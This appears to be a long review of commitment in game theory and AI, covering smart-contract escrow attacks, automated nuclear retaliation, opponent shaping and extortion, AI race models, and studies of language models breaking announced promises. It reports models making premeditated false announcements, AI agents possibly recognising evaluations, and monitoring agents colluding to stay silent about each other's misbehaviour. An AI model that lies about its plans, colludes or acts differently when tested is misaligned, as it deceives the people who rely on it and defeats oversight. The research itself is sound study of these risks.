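Some of these payoffs require the players to randomise together. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If both fight, they get 2 each. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. If they randomise separately and do equally well, they can average at most 3.125 each, because they sometimes both fight or both give up. Tossing a shared coin to decide who fights would give them an average of 5 each.

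Two players can simulate a coin toss without a trusted person to toss the coin. Each secretly submits a 1 or a 2 under a contract that gives the prize to the first player if the numbers match and to the second if they don't. If one player picks at random, the other can't change the odds.

The theorem does little to predict which outcome the players will reach. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the devices can support payoffs of 30 each, or an average of about 36.7 for one player and 20 for the other. Each player may therefore want to be the first to propose a device, which brings back the incentive to race. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination and suggest that players could use cheap talk to settle on a contract.

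Conditional commitments can also harm people outside the game. Kalai and colleagues mention shops that promise to match any competitor's price. This can make charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller, even though the promise sounds good for customers.

### Absolute commitments

In Tennenholtz's game, both players submit their programs at the same time, but on a blockchain, one player may publish a smart contract before the other. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) studies games in which players can make irrevocable commitments one after another, and each commitment can depend on those that others make later. The paper calls these absolute commitments.

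In a simple example, agent 2 has a coin and can keep it or give it to agent 1. Agent 1 can then trigger nuclear annihilation, which is the worst outcome for both. Without commitments, agent 2 keeps the coin, because agent 1 would never want to carry out the threat. But if agent 1 can first commit to triggering annihilation unless it gets the coin, agent 2 hands it over.

Working backwards from the end of the game to the start identifies every outcome that the leader, the agent that commits first, can force. The leader can commit to either branch at its own moves. At the follower's moves, the leader can steer the follower towards an outcome on one branch if it can commit to something worse for the follower on the other. Game theorists call the set of outcomes the leader can force from the start of the game the inducible region. In the coin game, this region contains every outcome except annihilation.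 The leader then chooses the outcome it likes best from the region.

The leader can also make threats about the follower's commitments. In earlier work, Landis and Schwartzbach showed that in an auction for space on a blockchain, the first agent to commit can get its transaction included for free and force the others into a lottery for the remaining space. All the bidders benefit at the expense of the miner, who would normally collect their fees.

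A contract can make such a threat without analyzing another contract. It can require the other player to publish one exact piece of code, and check only whether the text matches. This avoids the difficult problem of predicting what an arbitrary program will do, but it makes the contract sensitive to small differences in wording, as CliqueBot is.

Landis and Schwartzbach call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding absolute commitments leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged, whatever order the players commit in. For example, a game is resilient if its normal equilibrium is every player's favourite outcome. The coin game isn't resilient, because agent 1's commitment transfers the coin.

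There is probably no efficient way to check every game for resilience, because the problem is NP-hard for games with more than two agents, even when only one of them can commit. The paper does give a fast method for two-agent games in which both agents see every move. A designer may therefore be able to check a simple sale between two agents but not a large market.

Giving more agents the power to commit doesn't necessarily protect the others. In one of the paper's examples, agent i threatens agent j with an outcome that depends on what agent k will do. If k commits before i, it can promise to respond in a way that makes the threat harmless. But if k commits last, i can word its threat so that it works whatever k does. The paper proves that, in general, if a game isn't resilient with some number of committers, adding more can't make it resilient.

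### Two escrow schemes

Escrow is meant to let two strangers trade without trusting each other. Landis and Schwartzbach compared two smart-contract escrow schemes and found that only one is resilient.

The first scheme is for digital goods. The seller publishes a hash of the item, a short code that anyone with the item can recompute to check that it is the right one. Both sides pay a deposit, and the buyer also pays the price into the contract. After delivery, the buyer can accept the item or dispute it. In a dispute, the contract checks the hash, and whoever was wrong loses their deposit.

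Suppose the item is worth 20 to the buyer, the price is 10 and each deposit is 5. Leaving out what the item is worth to the seller, the payoffs are as follows, with the buyer's first:

| | Buyer accepts | Buyer disputes |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller sends the item** | 10, 10 | 5, 10 |
| **Seller sends something else** | −10, 10 | 0, −5 |

Normally, the seller sends the item and the buyer accepts it. But suppose the seller commits first, and the commitment is to send the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer does better to comply, because refusing yields 0, while a buyer who receives the item, disputes it falsely and loses the deposit still comes out 5 ahead.

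The seller gets 10 either way, so it has no financial reason to make this threat. The result depends on the assumption that each agent prefers to leave the other worse off when its own payoff is unaffected. The attack also depends on the buyer being able to commit, because a buyer that can't will accept the right item once it has it.

In the simplified version of the scheme, a deposit of more than 10 would stop the attack, because the buyer would rather lose the sale. In the full version, the seller can also send meaningless data, and can threaten to do so however large the deposit is.

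The second scheme uses an outside arbiter. The buyer pays the price into the contract and can dispute the delivery by adding a deposit. The seller can then give in or add its own deposit. If the seller adds one, the arbiter decides who is honest. The arbiter sometimes makes mistakes, but is right more than half the time.

Suppose the price and the deposits are all 10, and the arbiter is wrong 10% of the time. A seller who forces the buyer into a false dispute wins 10 in 90% of cases and loses its deposit of 10 in the rest. Its average gain is 8, compared with 10 from an ordinary sale, so the seller has no reason to attack. Landis and Schwartzbach prove that this scheme is resilient whichever side commits first. They warn that smart contracts already in use on major blockchains may be open to attacks like the one on the first scheme.

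### Retaliation without a human decision

Each new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach use these "letters of last resort" as an example of a strategy that executes itself, assuming the commanders obey. Retaliating wouldn't save anyone at home, but the possibility of retaliation may prevent the strike.

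Perimeter, the Soviet system described in the first section, was meant to make retaliation less dependent on people who might be dead or unwilling. How much this adds to a threat depends on how much the attacker would lose. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 from a strike that goes unanswered and lose 100 if the victim retaliates. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 9%, so a human commander who would probably refuse to fire may still be enough to deter it. If the attacker would lose only 10, the chance has to be above 50% to deter the attack, so automation could make more difference.

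Removing the human also removes a chance to catch mistakes. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a false alarm that would trigger the system, and that a human would stop nine out of ten of the resulting launches. Over 30 years, the chance of an accidental launch is about 3% with the human and 26% without.

An override weakens the threat if an attacker expects the operators to hesitate after a real strike. It wouldn't weaken deterrence if people used it only for false alarms, but an attacker can't be sure they will use it only then. The exit in the gambling version of Chicken had the same problem.

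A secret automatic system carries the same risk of accidents as a visible one but doesn't deter anyone. Even a visible system may fail if the opponent has committed first. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine a prime minister who learns that enemy submarines will attack if Britain writes a letter ordering retaliation. Writing the letter would cause the strike it was supposed to prevent, while forbidding retaliation would leave Britain defenceless.

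If Britain could commit first, it might announce that it will not order retaliation if its enemies make the same commitment, but will attack pre-emptively if they don't. In the example, its enemies comply and all the submarines can return to port. This peaceful outcome depends on a threat of nuclear war, which works only if everyone sees it in time and nothing triggers it by accident.

### What opponents can verify in practice

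Most opponents know much less about an AI agent than these models assume. They may be able to send it questions but not see how it works, or they may know only which company made it. Duclaux and colleagues extended program equilibrium to such cases by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other program might be, instead of the other program's code.

Suppose an agent knows only the name of its opponent's developer, and believes that 80% of that developer's programs would be friendly to it. It might follow a rule of being friendly whenever this figure is at least 70%. But a player could then submit an aggressive program from the same developer and get 50 instead of 30, because the agent would see the same name and still be friendly.

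Duclaux and colleagues call it an undetectable deviation when a player changes what its program does without changing what the other player sees. They prove that if both players can always do this, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game, leaving aside equilibria in which players choose programs at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual aggression. Information about an agent makes its commitment credible only if the agent couldn't behave differently without changing that information.

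Testing an agent may not meet this condition. If opponents see only its behaviour on certain test inputs, its owner can change what it does on every other input. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that tests can deter opportunism only if the agent can't tell them apart from real interactions. They connect this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

A developer's name may also reveal little about a model's behaviour. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play Chicken and four other games. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 refused to yield in 96% of rounds of Chicken, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions always yielded. The 8-billion version had one of the two lowest scores in that game. Its opponents couldn't see its choice before making their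 own, so it had no way to make them yield.

The study also tested software that picks a new model for each round without showing its choice to the opponent. Picking a stubborn model this way isn't a commitment, because the opponent can't react to it and the owner can choose another model in the next round.

An opponent with full access to a language model would still struggle to verify its commitment. The same code can produce many different behaviours, depending on billions of numbers set during training. Reading those numbers doesn't reveal what the model will do, and nobody has a general method for proving how a large model will act in every situation. The opponent could run a copy, but it would need to know the exact instructions and messages the model will receive. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that making agents reveal their source code may be impractical.

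The owner can also change the agent after others have inspected it. A developer can update the model, and a business using it can rewrite its instructions in a few seconds. Unless something outside the model prevents or penalises these changes, the owner can abandon the commitment and lose almost nothing. A smart contract could hold a deposit that the owner loses if the agent breaks the commitment, but this works only for actions that the contract or an arbiter can observe.

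Making agents easier to verify isn't always desirable. In Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency let equilibria support more cooperation. Some safety methods rely on AI agents checking one another and reporting bad behaviour. If each agent would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither reported than if both did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation means staying silent. Agents that could read each other's code might be able to commit credibly to staying silent.

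## What do learning algorithms do when they can commit?

So far we have mostly worked out what well-informed agents should do, but a learning algorithm starts without that knowledge. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions) so that rewarding actions become more likely. It plays the same game for thousands or millions of episodes (single runs of the game).

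During training, the environment usually resets after every episode. An agent that binds itself to a bad action is stuck with it for the rest of that episode, then gets all its options back. This kind of training can show whether agents learn to make and accept commitments, and how they divide the gains. It is much less suited to studying a mistake that an agent can make only once, because the agent learns by making the mistake many times.

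### Contracts that change the payoffs

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, let learning agents sign contracts that move reward from one agent to another. Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get −1 each, two defectors get −2 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while the other agent gets −3. Under the contract, anyone who defects transfers 1.5 to the other. Cooperating is then better whether the other agent cooperates (−1 rather than −1.5) or defects (−1.5 rather than −2). Any transfer above 1 would have this effect. The transfer works as an exit cost, because agents can still defect but no longer gain by it.

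One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. Payments happen automatically, so no agent can sign and then refuse to pay. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can see the whole game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total reward. The proposer keeps the entire gain, because it only has to leave the others no worse off than without a contract. The result can fail when two or more agents may propose, since an agent can use its own contract to improve what it would get by rejecting someone else's.

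The experiments tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents. In one game, called Cleanup, agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow only if some agent cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns no reward, so selfish agents leave it to each other, but a contract can transfer reward to an agent for each piece of waste it removes. In another game, an ambulance loses 100 units of reward for each moment of delay and the cars ahead of it lose only 1, so the ambulance can give them some of its reward in return for letting it through.

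Standard training did poorly with contracts in the harder games, probably because the agents had to learn which contracts to propose before they knew how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training in two. For the first nine tenths, the agents practised under randomly drawn contracts. For the last tenth, they kept that behaviour fixed and learned which contracts to propose and accept. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this method reached the highest possible total reward for every group size. In the three more complex games, it nearly always matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise total reward. The exception was a harvesting game with two agents, where there was so much space that the agents hardly competed.

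Later studies build on this work using language models. The models negotiate their own contracts in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) and vote on proposed contracts in *CoopEval* (2026).

### Agreements that need everyone's consent

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* removes the payments and lets agents commit to actions instead. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, then sees all the proposals and accepts or rejects the whole set. If everyone accepts, the environment carries out the proposed actions. Otherwise, each agent chooses its action freely. Each agent learns separate policies for proposing, for accepting or rejecting, and for choosing an action when there is no agreement.

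An agent's proposal affects its reward partly by changing whether the other agents accept. The paper's method, differentiable commitment learning, includes this effect in the gradient it uses to improve the agent's proposal policy. The gradient shows how small changes to the policy would change the expected reward, and the method calculates it by differentiating through the other agents' acceptance policies. Acceptance is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation. In one version, agents can read each other's policies, while in another they have to estimate them from behaviour.

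In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose that without an agreement both agents defect and get −2. The opponent proposes to cooperate. It accepts an agent's offer to cooperate with probability a, and its offer to defect with probability d. Offering to cooperate is worth −2 + a, and offering to defect is worth −2 + 2d. Early in training, when the opponent accepts either offer half the time, offering to defect looks better (−1 against −1.5). As the opponent learns to refuse one-sided deals, d falls towards zero and offering to cooperate becomes better.

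The agents learned to cooperate in this game. The paper compared them with agents that learned independently, agents that could follow a mediator trained to maximise everyone's total reward, and agents that used the contract method of Christoffersen and colleagues. The independent learners and the contract agents ended in mutual defection. The mediator did best when its training did not also require it to leave each agent better off.

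The failure of contracts is odd, because Christoffersen and colleagues had used them to reach full cooperation in a game with the same payoffs shifted by a constant. The later paper attributes the failure to the lack of a hand-designed set of contracts. The comparison may therefore reflect how much help each method received from its designers more than whether payments or binding actions work better.

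The second game is played on a row of four squares, with an agent at each end. For every square an agent has advanced towards the other's end, it gains 1 per round and the other loses 2. If both cross the row, each loses 3 per round, and if both stay at their own ends, neither loses anything. Only the agents using the new method learned to stay at their own ends.

In the third game, if only one agent is aggressive, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0. No agreement about a single round can benefit both agents. If they take turns, they average 0.5 each per round, but an agent that has just had its turn would rather not let the other have one. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time. A series of short commitments could not make this cooperation possible.

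The paper also tested groups of up to ten agents who could contribute to a common pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and shared equally. Over 99% of proposals won unanimous acceptance in every group size, but the gains did not keep up:

| Agents | Total gain | Total if everyone contributed fully |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.99 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.66 | 5.0 |

The totals in the last column assume that each agent can contribute one unit. The shortfall in the group of five is probably due to one free rider. In a group of three, one free rider would leave the two contributors with no gain, so they would have no reason to accept. In a group of five, the four contributors still gain 0.2 each, and the total is 2.0, almost exactly what the agents achieved. An agent can therefore get away with offering nothing when the others would rather accept than lose the deal.

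In this experiment, training also penalised proposals that left any agent worse off than it would be with no agreement, so the results did not come from self-interest alone. Every agreement needed unanimous consent, so no agent could bind itself first and force the others to adapt. The agents also had many chances to correct their mistakes, since training in the Prisoner's Dilemma ran for 10,000 iterations of 128 games each.

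### Shaping a rival's learning

An agent can influence others without a formal commitment stage. The simplest learning algorithms treat the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct when the others' policies are fixed, but not when they are also learning. In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its policy partly to influence what its opponent will learn. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the 2018 algorithm LOLA did this with an explicit model of the opponent, and a 2022 successor did it without one.

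Shaping resembles the leader-follower model. The shaper picks the policy that draws the most favorable response from the learner, and keeps that policy long enough for the learner to adapt. Garrido-Merchán describes shaping as a one-step version of the leader's problem, because the shaper looks ahead to the learner's next learning step instead of the learner's final best response. The commitment is implicit, since the shaper announces nothing and could change its policy at any time.

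*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) explains an extreme case that William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can follow a fixed rule that guarantees it a disproportionate share of any gains. In the first section's game, each player gets 30 if both are friendly and 20 if both are aggressive. If only one is aggressive, it gets 50 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, one such rule is to be friendly with probability 9/11 if the opponent was friendly in the last round, and aggressive otherwise.

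An opponent gets 20 a round if it is always aggressive and about 24.5 if it is always friendly, in which case the extortioner gets about 33.6. Whatever the opponent does, the extortioner's average gain above 20 is three times the opponent's. An opponent that cares only about its own reward will still learn to be friendly. It could instead stay aggressive until the extortioner changed its rule, reducing its own reward by about 4.5 a round and the extortioner's by about 13.6. But it would do so only if it understood that the extortioner's rule could change.

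Learning algorithms have found such rules without anyone programming them in. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents trained against simple learners learned policies that closely matched Press and Dyson's. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) reports similar behaviour in a larger game where agents collect coins on a grid. It also reports that a shaper with only one step of history could not shape its opponent in a game with a zero-sum equilibrium, because the opponent could switch to playing at random between episodes. A shaper needs enough memory to track what its opponent has learned, since the opponent keeps that learning when the game resets after each episode.

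Some learners do worse than extortion theory predicts. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model shaper averaged 3.96 in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while its opponent averaged 0.1. The opponent could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper exploited how its opponent learned as well as the payoffs.

Shaping can also reward good behaviour. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that works with more than two agents and in complicated environments. The method favours actions that benefit the other agents if the agent using it has done better than expected so far, and actions that hurt them if it has done worse. The others can then learn that they do better when they treat that agent well.

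In Chicken, shaping determines which agent yields. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) found that two simple learners settle into one always insisting and the other always yielding. When both agents took account of each other's learning, the one that expected its opponent to adapt faster could push the opponent into yielding. The paper likens moving towards unconditional insistence to "throwing the steering wheel out the window". This slightly overstates the commitment, since the driver can't get the wheel back but a learning agent can still change its policy.

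### When both sides shape

The quantity game from the second section shows what can go wrong. Suppose both firms gradually adjust their output in whichever direction seems profitable. A simple learner treats its rival's output as fixed. A shaper expects its rival to cut half a unit for every unit the shaper adds, as a follower eventually would.

If only one firm tries to shape the other's learning, it becomes the leader and its rival the follower. If both try, each expects the other to cut output, but neither does. They stop expanding at 4.8 units each, where the price is 2.4 and each earns about 11.5.

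| | Rival learns simply | Rival shapes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm learns simply** | 16, 16 | 9, 18 |
| **Firm shapes** | 18, 9 | 11.5, 11.5 |

Shaping is a dominant strategy here, yet both firms would earn more if neither shaped. They lose money because each has a false model of the other.

Two extortioners also do badly together. If both follow the 9/11 rule, each is friendly less and less often, until both are permanently aggressive and earn 20 each. In Chicken, two agents that moved towards always insisting would collide in every round. The collisions would last only while both agents kept their policies, because either could gain immediately by yielding.

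Further learning can turn extortion into cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* includes experiments with a mixed group, in which learning-aware agents met both simple learners and one another. Even when the learning-aware agents began by always defecting, they soon learned to shape the simple learners, and somewhat later they learned to cooperate fully. Mutual defection was not an equilibrium in this group because an agent could do better by shaping the simple learners. Agents permanently committed to extortion at the intermediate stage could not have gone on to cooperate.

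### When physics makes the commitment

In a robot, momentum can make a choice irreversible without any contract. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Induced Commitment in Learning-Based Robotic Penalty Kicks*, trained a humanoid robot to take penalties against a four-legged goalkeeper, mostly in simulation. To find when the kicker could no longer change sides, they stopped the simulation at different moments, told the kicker to aim at each side and recorded where the ball went. The kicker could still send the ball either way until about 0.29 seconds before contact. Half a second before contact, while it could still change sides, its movements already predicted its final choice with 92% accuracy.

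The goalkeeper can dive early or wait. Suppose it saves 70% of shots when it dives the right way, 10% when it dives the wrong way and 50% when it waits. If the kicker aims left two thirds of the time, diving left saves 50%, the same as waiting. The kicker can therefore aim at one side up to two thirds of the time without raising the goalkeeper's save rate above 50%. If waiting saved only 40% or less, the kicker would have to split its shots evenly. Geng and colleagues proved this relationship in general, though their analysis treats the two sides as symmetrical.

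The option value of waiting depended on how much a goalkeeper could still do with what it learned. A basic goalkeeper read 37% of shots correctly and saved 24%. One that waited read 73% correctly but saved only 25%, presumably because it had less time left to reach the ball. One with a retrained prediction system read 72% correctly and saved 47%. In a separate test against scripted feints, a goalkeeper saved 74% of shots when it waited and 50% when it followed an early prediction.

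Here the commitment is irreversible within an episode, and nobody has to enforce it. But a robot that misses a penalty loses only that penalty, and it gets many more in training.

### Populations that choose whether to commit

Evolutionary simulations follow a population whose members copy strategies that do well. Song and Han (2025), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, simulated 100 players who could refuse to play. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and when only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. If either player refuses, both get an exit payoff between 0 and 1. Before playing, they can make a mutual commitment, which costs each of them a fee and takes effect only if both accept. Each of the 18 strategies specifies whether to accept, what to do if the commitment forms and what to do if it doesn't.

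The option to leave made players slightly more willing to commit, but it didn't make them cooperate. Once commitment cost anything, cooperation fell to almost zero and most players left. The commitment had no penalty, so a player could accept it and then leave.

Song and Han then added rewards for keeping the commitment. A strict rule rewarded only committed players who cooperated, while a flexible rule also rewarded those who left. Suppose the reward and the exit payoff are both 0.5, and the partner will either cooperate or defect. Cooperating then beats leaving if the partner cooperates more than 50% of the time under the strict rule. The threshold rises to 75% under the flexible rule, because a player who leaves also collects the reward, without risk.

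The simulations showed the same difference between the strict and flexible rules. With an exit payoff of 0.1, a strict reward above about 0.75 moved the population from defection to widespread cooperation. The flexible rule also encouraged cooperation, but as the exit payoff rose, more players committed, left and took the reward. Even so, the flexible rule could produce higher total welfare when leaving was valuable and the reward budget was small, because discouraging exit to sustain cooperation can also keep players in a game they would do better to leave.

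*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses similar methods to study two teams racing to build an AI product. The race takes 100 rounds on average and the prize is 10,000. Safety work costs a team 1 per round and slows it down. A team that skips this work moves s times as fast, but with some probability it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has gained.

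When the prize far outweighs the other payoffs and skipping safety makes a team s times as fast, both teams benefit from skipping it if s times the chance of avoiding disaster is more than 1. But the population moves towards safety on its own only if this product is below one third, because a lone team that skips safety wins the whole prize. If skipping safety makes a team 50% faster, both teams benefit from skipping it when the risk of disaster is below about 33%, but the population moves towards safety only when the risk is above about 78%. When the risk is between these two thresholds, the teams would be better off if both were safe, but competition pushes them to skip safety.

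Punishing every team that takes risks helps in this middle range, but it can reduce welfare when the risk is low. Han and colleagues instead let teams choose whether to make a mutual commitment to safety, and punished only the teams that broke it. Either the other team or an outside institution could impose the punishment, which slowed down the offender and, if the other team imposed it, that team too. They report that voluntary commitments backed by sanctions led to good outcomes at every level of risk, but commitments without enforcement were not enough.

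"Good" here means good for the teams. A disaster does not harm outsiders, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race. If it did, the teams should stop taking risks well before the disaster probability reached 33%, and leaving uncommitted teams unpunished would be harder to defend. The population also learns which strategies work by running the race repeatedly. If the first disaster ended the race for everyone, no later generation could copy the safer teams.

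### Pricing rules as commitments

Sellers already use software that commits them to a way of responding. A pricing algorithm sets a price according to what rivals charge and keeps doing so until someone rewrites it. In the price game from the second section, suppose firm A updates its price once a week and firm B's software responds within the hour. A is then the leader, and B undercuts it and earns 25 to A's 18. Both charge more than they would if they chose at the same time, even though they have not colluded.

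B may do better still with software that always matches A's price. Suppose customers will pay at most 10. A keeps half the customers whatever it charges, so it charges 10 and each firm earns 40. Once A has set that price, B could earn 49 by cutting its own to 7. The matching rule works only if A expects B not to rewrite it during the week, so rewriting it has to cost B more than 9.

In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), the economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay model firms that choose algorithms instead of prices, with some able to update faster than others. They compared the model with frequent price records for allergy medicines at five large online retailers in the United States. Some retailers changed prices within hours and others only about once a week, and the faster ones tended to charge less for the same products. This fits the model's prediction that a fast firm undercuts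 a slow one, but lower costs or different customers could also explain part of the gap. The prices come from a real market that doesn't reset, but the commitments are short because a retailer can replace an algorithm it regrets.

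## Do language-model agents keep promises and contracts?

A language model can announce what it will do, which the learning algorithms of the previous section mostly could not. The announcement is cheap talk if it has no direct effect on payoffs and binds nobody. In theory, listeners can still learn from cheap talk if the speaker would want to follow through once they believed it. They should ignore it if the speaker gains by saying one thing and doing another. Experiments in 2026 tested how far language models keep such promises, and whether they react differently when a contract backs the promise.

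### Promises written by the experimenters

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models: GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B and two sizes of Qwen3. They played six games, each played once in groups of three to five. The prompt described the game, listed what the model had "publicly announced" and what the others had announced, and asked what the model would actually do. The experimenters wrote all the announcements themselves and covered the possible combinations, so every model faced the same incentives.

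On average, the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash did so most often (68.2%) and Qwen3-30B least often (29.4%). Shi and colleagues then sorted the broken promises by whom they would help if everyone else kept their word:

| Effect of breaking the promise | How often models did it when they could |
|---|---|
| The agent gains and the group doesn't lose | 72.9% |
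| The agent gains and the group loses | 38.4% |
| The agent doesn't gain but the group does | 27.7% |
| Neither gains | 19.3% |

The models were therefore more willing to break a promise when nobody else would suffer. But the rates varied widely around the average of 38.4%. In the Diner's Dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally, and each diner orders a cheap or an expensive dish. With five diners, the expensive dish is always worth 3.8 more to the person who orders it, yet everyone gets 3 if all order the cheap dish and only 2 if all order the expensive one. GPT-5 broke its announcement in exactly half the cases. In a public goods game, where a player can contribute up to 5 tokens but does best by contributing nothing, GPT-5 broke its announcement in five out of six cases, or about 83%. We would expect these rates from a player that always follows its dominant strategy, whatever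 it has announced. Qwen3-30B never broke its announcement in the public goods game.

GPT-5 gave more weight to what others had announced. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. The best response is to match the lowest effort among the others. GPT-5 changed its effort in 83% of cases, always in a way that would raise its payoff if the others did as they had announced. Two players that both behave like this can fail to coordinate. If one announces 5 and the other 3, and each then matches the other's announcement, they swap efforts. The player who moved up to 5 gets −1, but would have gotten 3 by staying at 3.

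Qwen3-30B kept its word in more than 90% of the Weakest Link cases in which it could have gained by changing its effort at no cost to the group. This may reflect a failure to work out the better choice rather than scruples. Qwen3-30B was also hard to predict, giving the same answer all five times in only 22% of scenarios, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A rival that could test Claude in advance might predict its action well, even though Claude's announcement was a poor guide to that action.

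The main limit of the experiment is that the models did not choose their own promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks a promise assigned to it would probably break its own promises too, but this isn't obvious, because an agent has less reason to stand by a statement it didn't choose to make. The models were also prompted to maximise their payout and given no reason to value keeping their word. The experiment therefore tested whether an announcement restrains a model instructed to pursue its own payoff, and the results may be weak evidence about how a model instructed to honour agreements would behave.

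### Promises the models chose

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much the same team, presented in July 2026, removed the first limitation. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games for ten rounds in groups of five. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose its action in private. It then saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others, and those ratings went into its next prompt.

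With five copies of the same model in each group, the agents broke their announcements at these average rates:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| El Farol Bar (go only if under half the group goes) | 49.3% | 36.6% | 98.6% |
| Tragedy of the Commons (fish without emptying the lake) | 74.2% | 53.8% | 10.1% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
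| Public goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0.0% | 25.0% |

No model was the most honest in every game. Llama broke nearly all its promises at the bar and kept about nine in ten at the lake. The averages also conceal large changes over time:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT, Diner's Dilemma | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
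| GPT, public goods | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude, public goods | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Agents that became more honest did not always become more cooperative. In the public goods game, the GPT agents learned to announce selfish choices truthfully, and their average payoff was almost exactly 5 by the end, which is what each agent gets when nobody contributes. The Claude agents also became more honest, but their payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, so some of them were contributing. In the Diner's Dilemma, the all-Llama groups cooperated despite making false announcements. They almost always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned nearly 3 each, more than if they had all ordered what they announced.

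Shi and colleagues called a broken promise premeditated if the agent privately planned a different action from the one it announced, and then followed that plan. For example, an agent might plan to order the expensive dish, announce the cheap one, and then order the expensive one. Broken promises did not count as premeditated if the agent had planned to keep its word but changed its mind at the end. Most broken promises were premeditated in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and game in which any were broken. For GPT, nearly all were premeditated in the Diner's Dilemma, but only 4.5% were in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

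This seems to conflict with the earlier study, in which an automated judge found that most models' explanations of their broken promises showed little or no awareness of breaking one. The results may differ because the first study asked models for brief reasons for a single choice, while the second asked them in advance, as separate questions, what they would do and what they would announce, then reminded them of their plan in later prompts. Both studies measure what models write about their choices, and Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the action.

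### How much a promise is worth to a rival

An agent can reasonably act on a promise that might be broken, but the more it stands to lose, the more reliable the promise must be. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0. Everyone else gets 1 if at least one player volunteers, and −5 if nobody does. If only one other player promises to volunteer, an agent should rely on that promise only if the other player is more than 5/6 (about 83%) likely to keep it.

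The models often relied on promises that nobody kept. In the first round, the average payoff in the all-Claude and all-Llama groups was −5, so nobody volunteered in any of either model's 20 groups. Yet 60% of the Claude agents and 98% of the Llama agents broke their announcements, so they must have said they would volunteer. Each could have gained by backing out if another agent had kept its promise. In the second round, average payoffs rose to about −0.5 for Claude and 0.1 for Llama, so some agents had begun to volunteer.

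Mixing models in a group also led to unequal payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT agents, which earned 2.37 each. Among four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. It did even worse when it announced last, after seeing the others' announcements. Shi and colleagues infer that Llama treated announcements as a way to coordinate, while GPT and Claude treated them as cheap talk. When the others announced the cheap dish but ordered expensive ones, Llama ordered the cheap dish and helped pay for theirs.

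This explanation doesn't fit all the results. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 each, 2.85 more than the GPT agents. A model's tendency to trust announcements may therefore depend on the mix of players or the order in which they speak. The gaps were also much smaller in several other games.

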